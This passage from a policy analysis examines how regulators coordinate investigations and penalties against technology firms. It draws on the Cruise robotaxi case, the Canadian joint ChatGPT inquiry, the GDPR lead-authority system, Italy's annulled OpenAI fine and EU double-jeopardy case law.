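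The most detailed account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October. News stories had blamed the taxi for the initial collision, and Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting those stories. The managers planned to play officials a 45-second video and answer questions, rather than explain what the car had done.

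Four sets of authorities received different versions of the same events: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is the federal road safety regulator; California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars; the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates them as a taxi service; and city officials, who had responded to the crash.

| Authority | What it learned on 3 October | What followed |
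|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed at the crucial part; a copy of the full video arrived later that day | Cruise left the dragging out of its 1-day and 10-day reports and included it in its 30-day report |
| DMV | A video over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging | Another government agency told the DMV; Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
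| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, with a written account that still left out the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times | They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes |

By the afternoon of 3 October, city officials understood what had happened and NHTSA had a video that showed it, but the DMV, which could take the cars off the road, did not know. It found out only because another agency mentioned the second movement.

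At a meeting on 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a new nine-minute video that omitted the clearest camera angles of the dragging. The officials insisted on the original. Three days later they accused Cruise of misleading them, and on 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. The order cited both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it.

Some facts remain in dispute. The Cruise employee who called the CPUC said he had offered to show the video, while the CPUC analyst who took the call swore that the employee had not. Quinn Emanuel found some support for the employee's account in internal messages, but it did not interview any regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

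Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, reasoning in part that Cruise would hardly have hidden from the DMV a video that it gave to NHTSA the same day. That argument assumes that Cruise expected the agencies to share what they received. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission concerns the written report rather than the meetings, but it makes the law firm's conclusion seem too favorable to Cruise.

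The sanctions arrived separately over 13 months.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | October 2023 | Immediate suspension of driverless permits |
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, a corrective action plan and regular reports |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A commission judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, and Cruise eventually paid that amount. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information.

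NHTSA's order also requires Cruise to meet with agency officials every quarter, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Prosecutors can revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks the terms of the deferred prosecution agreement, which include a safety compliance programme and annual reports. They gave Cruise credit for publishing the internal investigation and for sharing some privileged documents with them. Evidence that a company gathers for one purpose can end up in a criminal case, as it did here with Cruise's agreement.

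The three fines total just over $2.1 million, and all of them were for what Cruise had told the authorities rather than for the crash. The injured woman's settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million (SFist, *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty*, 2024). The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than any of the fines. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024), and cut about a quarter of its staff.

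Having several authorities helped, because the DMV might have stayed ignorant for longer if no other agency had seen the video. But the correction depended on officials happening to talk. A shared folder with the full video and one written account, open to every authority from the first day, would have been more reliable and made it much harder for Cruise to give each a different version.

### A joint investigation, step by step

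Four Canadian privacy offices went well beyond sharing files by running a single inquiry into OpenAI's ChatGPT and publishing one report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

The federal office began investigating alone in April 2023, after someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. In May it closed that case and joined the offices of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Each office opened an investigation under its own law, and they agreed to run the four together to combine their expertise and spare themselves and OpenAI duplicated effort.

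OpenAI argued that the two offices could not both have jurisdiction, because British Columbia's privacy law does not apply where the federal law does. The offices replied that a federal order exempts activity inside British Columbia from the federal law, and that legislators designed the two laws to fit together. The province's Court of Appeal had recently confirmed the provincial office's jurisdiction in another joint investigation, although the company in that case was seeking a further appeal. Companies had raised the same objection in earlier joint inquiries. Regulators can still face disputes over jurisdiction when they investigate jointly, and the joint investigation itself may give a company a new argument.

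The offices then settled on seven common questions, instead of giving each office a separate part of the case. They asked whether OpenAI had:

- collected personal information for an appropriate purpose
- obtained valid consent
- been open about its models
- taken reasonable steps to make information about people accurate
- let people see, correct and delete their information
- set limits on how long it kept the information
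- taken responsibility for complying with the law

They limited the case to ChatGPT and the two models behind it at the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and excluded products that other companies had built on OpenAI's models.

All four offices relied on the same evidence. OpenAI sent long written answers through its lawyers. Investigators interviewed its employees at its San Francisco headquarters, by video and at the federal office in Gatineau. Between November 2023 and May 2024 they tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory, creating accounts, exporting data and trying to find out whom OpenAI treated as a public figure. They also used news articles and research papers, but for context rather than as proof.

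The offices then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with their reasoning and recommendations, and met with the company several times to discuss it. This stage lets a company correct mistakes, and much of the bargaining happens here. OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it complied with the laws in most respects. It also described new safeguards, but none of them applied to the two models under investigation.

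### What the Canadian offices found

The offices found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information, including details about people's health, political views and children. Many users did not know that OpenAI trained its models on their conversations. People had no effective way to correct or delete what ChatGPT said about them, and OpenAI had released the product without a policy on how long to keep the data.

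OpenAI had not measured how accurate ChatGPT was about people either. The offices cited a co-founder's published remark that factual accuracy had been the company's biggest concern before the launch, and that it decided to launch based on "limited evaluations". OpenAI did not dispute the remark but argued that the offices should not rely on it. The offices reasonably thought it was relevant, since it suggests that OpenAI knew about the problem when it released ChatGPT.

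The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists several changes OpenAI had made by the time the report came out. A new filter detects and masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. ChatGPT can search the web for current information about someone who has asked for a correction, and OpenAI can block individual facts about a public figure without blocking everything else. The company also adopted a formal retention policy and retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

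OpenAI also promised to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats, to make exported data easier to read, and to test a safeguard for the children of public figures. The last of these deadlines fell in early November 2026. OpenAI must send the offices quarterly reports with evidence until it has met all its commitments.

These commitments are weaker than what the offices first asked for. The preliminary report recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. It also recommended that OpenAI make its models unlearn information collected without consent, or show why this was impossible. The offices acknowledged that the commitments differed "in many respects" from their recommendations, and assessed whether the commitments met the same aims.

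### One set of facts, four decisions

The four offices agreed on what OpenAI had done and that it had broken the law. They disagreed on whether its changes were enough.

| Office | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | PIPEDA | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Provincial privacy law | Unresolved |
| Alberta | Provincial privacy law | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Provincial privacy law | Unresolved on consent and retention; conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; no finding on openness or accuracy |

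"Conditionally resolved" means that the office found a breach but accepts that the company's promises will fix it if the company keeps them.

Consent was the main reason for the split. OpenAI trained its models on text copied from public websites, and it could not realistically ask everyone mentioned there for consent. The federal office read its law in a "pragmatic and flexible" way, balancing privacy against businesses' need to use personal information, and accepted the new filter and other safeguards. British Columbia and Alberta said their laws were more specific and left them less room. In their view, OpenAI did not have consent for the scraped data and could not get it, so no safeguard could fix the problem.

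The federal commissioner also attributed the different conclusions to differences between the laws (Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*). That seems mostly right, although an office partly chooses how flexibly to read its law. He cannot issue orders, but that does not seem to explain why he accepted OpenAI's promises. He had no more power in the Grok case, which he declared unresolved a month later.

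The three provincial offices can issue binding orders. British Columbia and Alberta instead chose to join the common recommendations and help monitor OpenAI's progress, while Quebec added its own recommendations and reserved the right to issue orders later. OpenAI can therefore keep offering ChatGPT across the country, even though two provinces consider its training data unlawful. This compromise is workable, but it leaves OpenAI and its competitors unsure what they can lawfully do in those provinces.

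### Orders to keep data and orders to delete it

The offices also disagreed about old training data. OpenAI said it would keep retired datasets in a locked archive so that researchers could check past results. The federal office accepted this in principle for datasets lawfully collected in future, provided OpenAI uses the archive for nothing else and regularly reviews whether it still needs the data. Quebec wanted OpenAI either to tell users specifically about this use or to destroy or anonymise the data once it had served its original purpose.

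OpenAI can satisfy both offices by following Quebec's stricter rule. But a company can't comply with both authorities if one orders it to keep data and the other orders it to delete the same data. In the insurer example, the device authority may want the vendor to preserve the faulty system and all its logs, which contain customers' health records. Even if the two authorities agree on every fact, the data protection authority may conclude that the vendor never had the right to hold those records and order it to erase them.

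The GDPR offers a solution, because people's right to have their data erased does not apply where someone needs the data for a legal claim. An authority can also restrict the use of data instead of ordering its deletion, so the company keeps the records but may not use them for anything else. The data protection authority could tell the vendor to move the logs to a locked archive, give only the investigators access, and delete the logs when the cases end. But it can do this only if it knows the device authority needs the logs, so the two should consult each other before either issues an order.

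Court orders are harder to coordinate, especially foreign ones. A judge in a private lawsuit may require a company to keep records that its users have asked it to delete, and an American court and a European privacy authority owe each other no duty of sincere cooperation. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it deletes conversations within 30 days when a user closes an account, with limited exceptions, including for legal purposes. This kind of exception lets the company obey a court, but users may not realise that it can keep their conversations because of a lawsuit they have no part in.

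### The evidence for joint work

It is hard to tell whether joint investigations are faster. The joint OpenAI inquiry took three years, while the federal office finished its Grok investigation alone in just under five months, but the cases are too different for this to count against joint work. The OpenAI inquiry covered seven questions under four laws and the whole process of training a language model, while the Grok case was about one kind of image. Laboratory testing in the OpenAI case ended two years before publication, so some of the delay probably came from legal analysis and talks with the company rather than from joint fact-finding.

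Separate inquiries can also be slow. In the Cruise case, the DMV acted within about three weeks, but NHTSA took almost a year to settle its penalty, even though it had the full video on the first day. Even within one case, these times are hard to compare because an emergency order needs less proof than a final decision.

The three years left the findings partly out of date. By the time the Canadian offices reported, OpenAI had retired both of the models they had examined, and they had not tested the newer ones. The offices did assess the new safeguards, but they relied partly on OpenAI's own descriptions of them.

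The case for lower costs rests mainly on authorities' expectations. The Canadian offices gave avoiding duplication as a reason for working together, not as a measured result. Des Hogan, who chairs Ireland's Data Protection Commission, likewise said in the EDPB's July announcement that joint operations would help authorities pool resources and enforce the law more efficiently. These expectations are plausible, since OpenAI had to respond to one preliminary report instead of four, and the provincial offices could use tests from a federal laboratory that they might not have been able to run themselves. But the four offices also had to spend staff time agreeing on a long text.

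The evidence on quality is somewhat better, although it comes from individual cases. The Canadian report shows that the offices disagreed about the law rather than the facts, which would be much harder to work out from four separate investigations. The Cruise case shows how a regulator can miss a central fact that other authorities already have. Neither case shows how much a joint inquiry changes a company's behaviour. OpenAI improved its safeguards during the Canadian investigation, but might have done so in response to the federal office alone, or for reasons unrelated to Canada.

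Authorities could collect better evidence with fairly little effort. For each case, joint or separate, they could record how many staff hours they spent, how many times they asked a company for the same document, and how long it took to get from the first report of harm to the first effective fix.

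## Letting one authority lead

In the Canadian inquiry into ChatGPT, four offices had to agree on the questions, the evidence and the text of a single report. A lead authority, acting for the others, can produce a single investigation with less negotiation. Anyone designing such a system has to decide:

- how to choose the leader, for example by the company's seat, the place where the harm happened, the most serious kind of harm, or expertise
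- what the other authorities may still do on their own
- who settles disagreements between them
- what happens if the leader is slow

### The GDPR's one-stop-shop

The GDPR's one-stop-shop system covers cross-border processing, where a company uses personal data through offices in several member states, or through one office in a way that substantially affects people in more than one state. The data protection authority of the country where the company has its main establishment takes the lead. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how to use the data. Ireland leads on Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft because they have their European headquarters there, and it leads the EU's privacy inquiry into Grok for the same reason.

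The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out the procedure, to which the GDPR adds the deadlines and voting rules:

1. Someone complains to an authority, or an authority opens a case itself. The lead investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned.
2. The lead sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned" objection.
3. If nobody objects, the lead adopts the decision. If somebody does, the lead can revise the draft.
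4. If the lead rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB, where the national authorities normally decide by a two-thirds majority. The result binds the lead.
5. The lead issues a final decision to the company, following the Board's ruling.

In an emergency, any other authority can take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for this process. If it wants permanent measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent decision, which should take two weeks. An authority can also handle a case that affects people only in its own country, or one that the lead declines.

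A company with no office in the EU has no lead authority, so every national authority can act separately. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for collecting photos of people's faces for its facial recognition service. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) notes that several other authorities took the same position, and the French and Greek authorities also ordered the company to delete the data. For generative AI, the EDPB runs a taskforce in which authorities exchange information about companies without an EU office, but each authority decides for itself.

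### Cases and disputes

The authorities registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 the year before, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report Recent Trends*. They started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and issued 572 final decisions. They also ran 1,173 procedures to identify which authority should lead and which others had a stake, so choosing a leader takes some work even under a single law. They mostly helped each other informally, exchanging voluntary assistance about 4,200 times and using the formal procedure 376 times.

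The Board made no binding decisions in 2025, which it credits to better cooperation. This is plausible, since Ireland fined TikTok about €530 million that year without a binding decision. Some authorities may also no longer think objecting is worth the trouble. The number of objections would help show which explanation is right, but the Board's figures do not include it.

The Board can settle a dispute between authorities fairly quickly, but the company can then keep the case in court for years. When several authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision on how WhatsApp explained its use of people's data, the Board required a much larger fine, and Ireland imposed €225 million in August 2021. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on an appeal in that case only in February 2026. Meta's challenges to the Board decisions behind its €390 million fine were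 still pending when the Board published its report.

Ireland has also taken the Board to court, arguing that the Board had no power to tell it to investigate Meta's handling of sensitive data further. Ireland lost in January 2025. The original complaint dated from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), so the dispute over what Ireland had to investigate was still going on nearly seven years later.

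These cases are unusually contentious, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary case takes. The Board's statistics give the number of cases and decisions but not how long they took. A new regulation will require the Board to publish the average duration.

### New deadlines from 2027

The GDPR tells the lead to produce its draft decision "without delay" but sets no date. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 now adds one. It came into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027, eucrim reports. It covers only complaints lodged and investigations opened after that, so it won't speed up Ireland's Grok inquiry. The text, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), contains these main deadlines:

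| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The authority that receives a complaint sends it to the presumed lead | 6 weeks |
| The presumed lead accepts the case or, if the authorities disagree about who should lead, refers the question to the Board | 6 weeks |
| The lead sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after it accepts the case |
| The others comment | 4 weeks, or 6 in some cases |
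| The lead submits a draft decision | 15 months after it accepts the case, with one extension of up to 12 months; 12 months under a simpler procedure |
| After objections, the lead revises the draft or refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months |

The summary of key issues may be the most useful change. It covers the main facts, the scope of the investigation, the legal questions and, where possible, the likely remedies, so the other authorities can object to the direction of a case before the lead has spent a year on it. If the authorities still can't agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead must ask the Board for an urgent decision. That should prevent another long argument like the one between Ireland and the Board.

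Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025) predicts that the regulation will "fundamentally reshape" cross-border enforcement. But a step that the lead authority takes after a deadline is still legally valid. If a complainant argues that the authority has failed to handle the complaint, a court must consider the delay.

Another safeguard applies only if the lead has extended the 15-month deadline. One of the other authorities can then warn that people need protection. If the lead misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the case is urgent, and the authority that gave the warning can take temporary measures on its own territory. Read literally, the law does not presume urgency if the lead overruns the first 15 months without an extension, so the other authorities would have to prove it in the ordinary way.

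Even if everyone meets every deadline, a disputed complaint can take more than three years. The draft decision may arrive about 30 months after the complaint, and the objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision can add another eight months. These deadlines are better than none, but the process is too slow to rely on for stopping an AI system that is currently hurting people.

### Italy's ChatGPT case

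OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered several changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media.

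OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. Ireland's authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after Italy had opened formal proceedings.

The Garante then divided the case. It sent Ireland the breaches that it considered to be continuing and kept the ones that it considered complete before Ireland became the lead. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for the breaches it had kept and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI:

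- had not reported the March 2023 breach to it
- had not identified a legal basis for training its models before it started
- had not told people enough about how it used their data
- had no system to check users' ages
- had not run the campaign ordered in 2023

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the Italian privacy authority's fine against OpenAI the first on generative AI under the GDPR. On 18 March 2026, a judge at Rome's civil court annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

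The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its first EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to that country's authority, unless the original authority has already made its final decision. The Garante decided almost nine months after Ireland became the lead, so in the judge's view it should have transferred the whole file. Other national authorities had done so.

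The Garante answered that the opinion concerned only continuing breaches. It cited the opinion's statement that the questions at issue "mainly" involved those. The judge thought that "mainly" did not exclude finished breaches. She also objected that a court would have to examine the breaches in detail to determine which authority could investigate them, and that one case could be divided among several authorities.

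The resulting rule is easy for courts to apply, but it lets a company move its case partway through. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that this can cause worse problems than delay. According to the article's summary, the judge never explained how Ireland could have power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland does not have that power, no authority can now act on the launch of ChatGPT. The article applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek opened an EU office shortly before one of them fined it, all the pending cases could collapse.

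The judgment does leave this open, as the paper says, but a complete gap is not inevitable. Under the 2019 opinion, the new lead authority is expected to continue the old proceedings, which would make little sense if that authority could not rule on earlier conduct. The judgment is also a first-instance ruling on one case and does not bind courts in other countries. The paper suggests that the question may need to go to the EU Court of Justice.

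One alternative would be to choose the lead authority when a case formally opens, which would have kept the OpenAI case in Italy. The Board chose a later date because it wanted the authority that decides a case to be able to enforce the decision, which is easier against a company with an office in the same country. It also wanted to avoid having two authorities that both think they are the lead, or none that does. A compromise would be to let the first authority finish its case on past conduct if it has already sent formal charges.

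The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the ruling as procedural in form but in practice a defeat for the authority on the merits. That seems accurate about the fine, but Italy's emergency ban had already led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks. Authorities can keep the power to impose such bans under a lead-authority system, because urgent measures do not depend on who will decide the case.

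### DORA's Lead Overseer

DORA, the EU law on computer security in finance, has a different method for choosing the lead authority. The method applies to "critical" technology suppliers, which many financial firms depend on and would find hard to replace. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and financial markets, draw up the list together. For each supplier, they appoint one of themselves as Lead Overseer, choosing the authority whose firms together hold the most assets among the supplier's financial customers. If those customers are mostly banks, for example, the European Banking Authority will usually lead. A supplier can't change its overseer by moving its headquarters, because the choice depends on its customers.

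The Lead Overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes to its security or its use of subcontractors. Staff from national supervisors join the inspection team. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

The Overseer cannot force the supplier to follow its recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not, and the Overseer can make a refusal public. After that, national supervisors have to apply pressure through the supplier's customers. They tell banks and insurers about the risk and check whether those firms deal with it. As a last resort, they can order a firm to suspend its use of the service or end the contract.

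This gives national supervisors a clear role after the leader has finished. The arrangement suits problems customers can work around, but it would be slow to correct a medical chatbot. The Overseer deals with computer risks, so a secure system that charges unfair prices would be mostly outside its work. In the insurer example, the vendor is probably too small to count as critical. If it qualified, the EU insurance authority would be the natural Overseer, and it could examine how the vendor tests updates but not whether the medical advice was safe.

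### The case for and against a leader

When one authority leads, a company can answer one set of questions and the authorities can work from one file. The 2025 regulation requires the lead to keep an electronic file that every authority concerned can open, and the authorities must normally share new information within a week. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* says that centralised enforcement can be more consistent, although national authorities are better placed to account for local circumstances.

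A lead authority can also build expertise that others lack. According to PPC Land, Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines. It blames a paper-based procedure and a lack of specialist legal staff. An authority in that position would struggle to investigate how a company trained a language model. Ireland's authority has about 175 staff, who work mostly on the global technology sector, and it can use what it learns about one platform when it investigates the next.

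But if one authority handles most of the largest companies, a delay there affects people across the EU. Supporters of the one-stop-shop can answer that the other authorities are allowed to help investigate and to act alone in an emergency. Those powers are essential. If California had needed to wait for the federal road safety regulator in the Cruise case, the driverless cars would have stayed on the road longer.

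Critics also worry about forum shopping, in which a company chooses its location to get the regulator it prefers. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the Rome ruling as evidence of a structural weakness that scholars and privacy advocates had already described. A company has a reason to prefer an authority that is busy or slow, but it is harder to show that this is why companies choose Ireland, since low corporate tax is an obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary four days after the ChatGPT bug and before Italy's ban. The timing looks suspicious, but OpenAI may well have been planning the move already, and the court made no finding about its motives.

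Ireland's fines do not look lenient either. Its four fines in 2025 made up about 46% of the total value of GDPR fines the EDPB recorded that year. But the campaign group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies, and many of the rest are still being challenged in court. The objections to Ireland's draft decisions on Meta and WhatsApp are better evidence that the choice of lead authority can change the result. Choosing the lead authority by where a company's customers are, as DORA roughly does, would reduce the incentive to shop around for a lenient regulator.

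A lead authority may also neglect harms outside its own field. This is a limited problem under the GDPR, because every authority applies the same law and can object if the lead misses something. The problem would be much more serious if a privacy regulator led an investigation into bad medical advice.

### Choosing a leader across several laws

The one-stop-shop determines which authority leads among those enforcing the same law, but the insurer example needs a leader across several laws. If the data protection authority led, the EDPB could correct its reading of the GDPR, but nobody could overrule it in a dispute with the insurance supervisor or the device authority. The data protection authority also could not make a finding under device law on the device authority's behalf. Financier Worldwide points out that EU legislators avoided creating a single enforcement system for the GDPR and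 the AI Act. The AI Office has exclusive competence over some systems, but that settles only who enforces the AI Act against their providers.

The 2025 regulation treats cases that involve other areas of law as difficult. Its preamble says these cases should not, in principle, go through the simpler cooperation procedure. But the regulation gives authorities outside data protection no vote and no right to object.

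When a case involves several laws, one authority could lead the fact-finding but not decide the whole case. It could keep the shared file, preserve the faulty version of the software, arrange interviews and ask the vendor the questions all the authorities share. Each authority would then apply its own law.

To test the ways of choosing a lead authority, suppose the insurer and all its customers are in Spain and the vendor has its EU headquarters in Ireland. As in the reporting timeline above, the insurer discovers the leak on day 0, the vendor hears of the hospital case on day 4, and the insurer finds the overcharging on day 9.

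| Criterion | Who would lead | When this is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | An authority in Spain if the insurer's seat counts, or in Ireland if the vendor's does | Day 0, but only the country |
| Main harm | Probably the device authority if physical injury comes first | Day 4 at the earliest |
| First report | The insurance supervisor, which must receive the DORA notice by 19:00 | Day 0 |

Choosing the lead authority by where a company has its seat works worst. Under the GDPR's preamble, the controller's authority should lead when a case involves both a controller and a processor, which would point to Spain. That is sensible because the customers are there too, but several Spanish authorities would still have to decide which of them should lead. If the rule used the vendor's seat instead, the vendor could influence the choice by moving, and the lead might be far from everyone who was harmed.

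Choosing the lead authority by the main harm fits the purpose better, but the authorities would have to compare very different harms. One customer is in hospital, thousands may have paid too much, and others have permanently lost control of their health records. A rule that puts risks to life first would settle most of these arguments, but the lead would change partway through because the case looks like a data leak on day 0. The device authority would then lead, though it may be the least qualified of the three to understand insurance pricing.

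Letting the authority that receives the first report lead settles the question within hours, and in this case the choice is fairly good. The insurance supervisor already knows the insurer, has power over its computer security, and probably enforces the AI Act for the pricing system. But it leads only because DORA has the shortest deadline. If the vendor had discovered the bad medical advice first, the device authority would have led the case. A company that expected this rule could also delay one report or hurry another to get the lead authority it wanted.

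A combination of these would probably work better than any one alone. The authority that receives the first report could start the shared file and alert the others. After a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, the authorities could choose a leader based on which harm is most serious and who has the power and expertise to examine the update. They would need to name someone in advance to break a tie. Once they have chosen a leader, the case should stay there unless they agree to transfer it, even if the company moves its seat or another harm is discovered.

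None of this should limit urgent action. On day 4, the device authority should be able to order the vendor to switch off the symptom checker without first asking the insurance supervisor or waiting for the authorities to choose a leader.

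## Adding up the penalties

A lead authority can gather the facts for everyone, but each authority still imposes its own fine under its own law. The main legal limit on the total is *ne bis in idem*, the rule against trying or punishing someone twice. Versions of it appear in Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in Protocol No. 7 to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that also covers countries outside the EU. Neither version bans a second fine outright, and much of the case law is about when an authority may impose one.

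### The bpost test

The leading EU case concerns postage discounts. In 2010 bpost, Belgium's established postal company, stopped giving mail preparation firms a discount on the combined volume of all their clients' mail and began to count each sender's mail separately. The postal regulator considered this discriminatory and fined bpost €2.3 million in July 2011. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million for abusing a dominant position through the same discounts. A Brussels court annulled the postal fine in 2016 after finding that the discounts were not discriminatory. bpost argued that the competition authority could not punish it for conduct that a court had already cleared.

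Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022), a company can invoke the protection only if four things are true:

- Both penalties are criminal in nature. National law may call a fine administrative, but it can still count as criminal because of the type of offence or the severity of the maximum penalty.
- One case has ended in a final decision on the merits. An acquittal counts as well as a conviction.
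- Both cases are against the same person or company.
- The material facts are identical, meaning that they are "inextricably linked together in time and space". Similar facts are not enough.

In competition law, the protection used to apply only if both laws also protected the same legal interest. That made it hard to use, because a postal law and a competition law nearly always protect different interests. The Court dropped the requirement so that the protection would not vary between fields. The aims of the two laws now matter only later, when an authority tries to justify a second penalty. Dobosz (2022), in *The Housekeeping of the Court of Justice*, asks whether "everything changed and yet nothing changed". Authorities did see a change, because a different aim no longer justifies a second penalty unless they also coordinate.

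The table sets out what can justify a second penalty for the same facts.

| Condition | What it requires | The Court's comments on bpost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The law gives both authorities power to act | This seemed to be so |
| Different laws and aims | The two laws do not punish the same offence or pursue the same objective | Postal rules open up the postal market, while competition law protects competition in general |
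| Predictability | Clear rules let a company foresee both the double penalty and the coordination between authorities | A Belgian law on cooperation between the authorities would be a suitable framework |
| Coordination and timing | The authorities coordinate in practice and run their cases close together | The cases ran partly in parallel, and a gap of nearly 17 months between decisions was short enough for a complex competition case |
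| Proportionate total | The second authority takes the first penalty into account, and the total fits the seriousness of the offences | A larger second fine is not excessive in itself |

The Court left the final answer to the Brussels court, including whether the two authorities had really coordinated. It also acknowledged that a court can apply the whole test only afterwards. The second authority therefore has to open a case before it knows whether the conditions will be met. If they are not, it breaks the rule just by bringing proceedings, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022). The second authority bears this legal risk, although coordination depends on both.

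### Penalties from several countries

On the same day, the Court ruled on a cartel between German sugar producers. Sugar from a Slovak subsidiary of Nordzucker had begun to reach Austrian customers, and in February 2006 the sales director of its rival Südzucker phoned Nordzucker to discuss the deliveries. Germany's competition authority mentioned the call in a 2014 decision that fined Südzucker €195.5 million. Austria's authority also wanted a fine, but a Vienna court dismissed its case in May 2019, according to the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *ECJ judgment on application of the non bis in idem principle published*. The court thought Germany had already punished the call.

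In *Nordzucker*, the EU Court ruled that Austria could act unless the German decision had relied on the cartel's object or effects in Austria. Merely mentioning the call did not meet that test. One clue was whether the German authority had based its fine only on sales in Germany, and Dobosz reports that it had. According to the Austrian Federal Competition Authority, Austria's Supreme Cartel Court upheld the authority's appeal in October 2022 and confirmed that the call broke competition law.

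If the German decision had covered Austria, a second fine would have been very hard to defend. As Dobosz explains, the Court allows two penalties only if their aims are complementary, and two competition authorities applying the same EU rule have the same aim. Market surveillance authorities in different countries would be in a similar position under the AI Act. If the vendor sold its faulty update in both Spain and Portugal, the Spanish authority should limit its decision to the harm in Spain and say so in its calculation. Otherwise, the vendor could argue that Spain had already punished it for the harm in Portugal.

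Regulators that keep to their own territories avoid double punishment, but the total penalty can still be high. The Dutch fine on the facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, did not prevent other countries from penalising it for collecting their own residents' photos.

A harder problem arises when a later penalty becomes final first, as happened in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. The company had fitted 10.7 million cars worldwide, about 700,000 of them in Italy, with software that distorted emissions tests. In August 2016 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined Volkswagen €5 million, the legal maximum, over the sale and advertising of the cars. In June 2018 German prosecutors fined it €1 billion for failing to supervise the software's development. They meant €5 million of that as punishment and the rest to take away what the company had gained.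 Volkswagen paid and gave up its right to appeal, so the German decision became final immediately, while the Italian fine was still in court.

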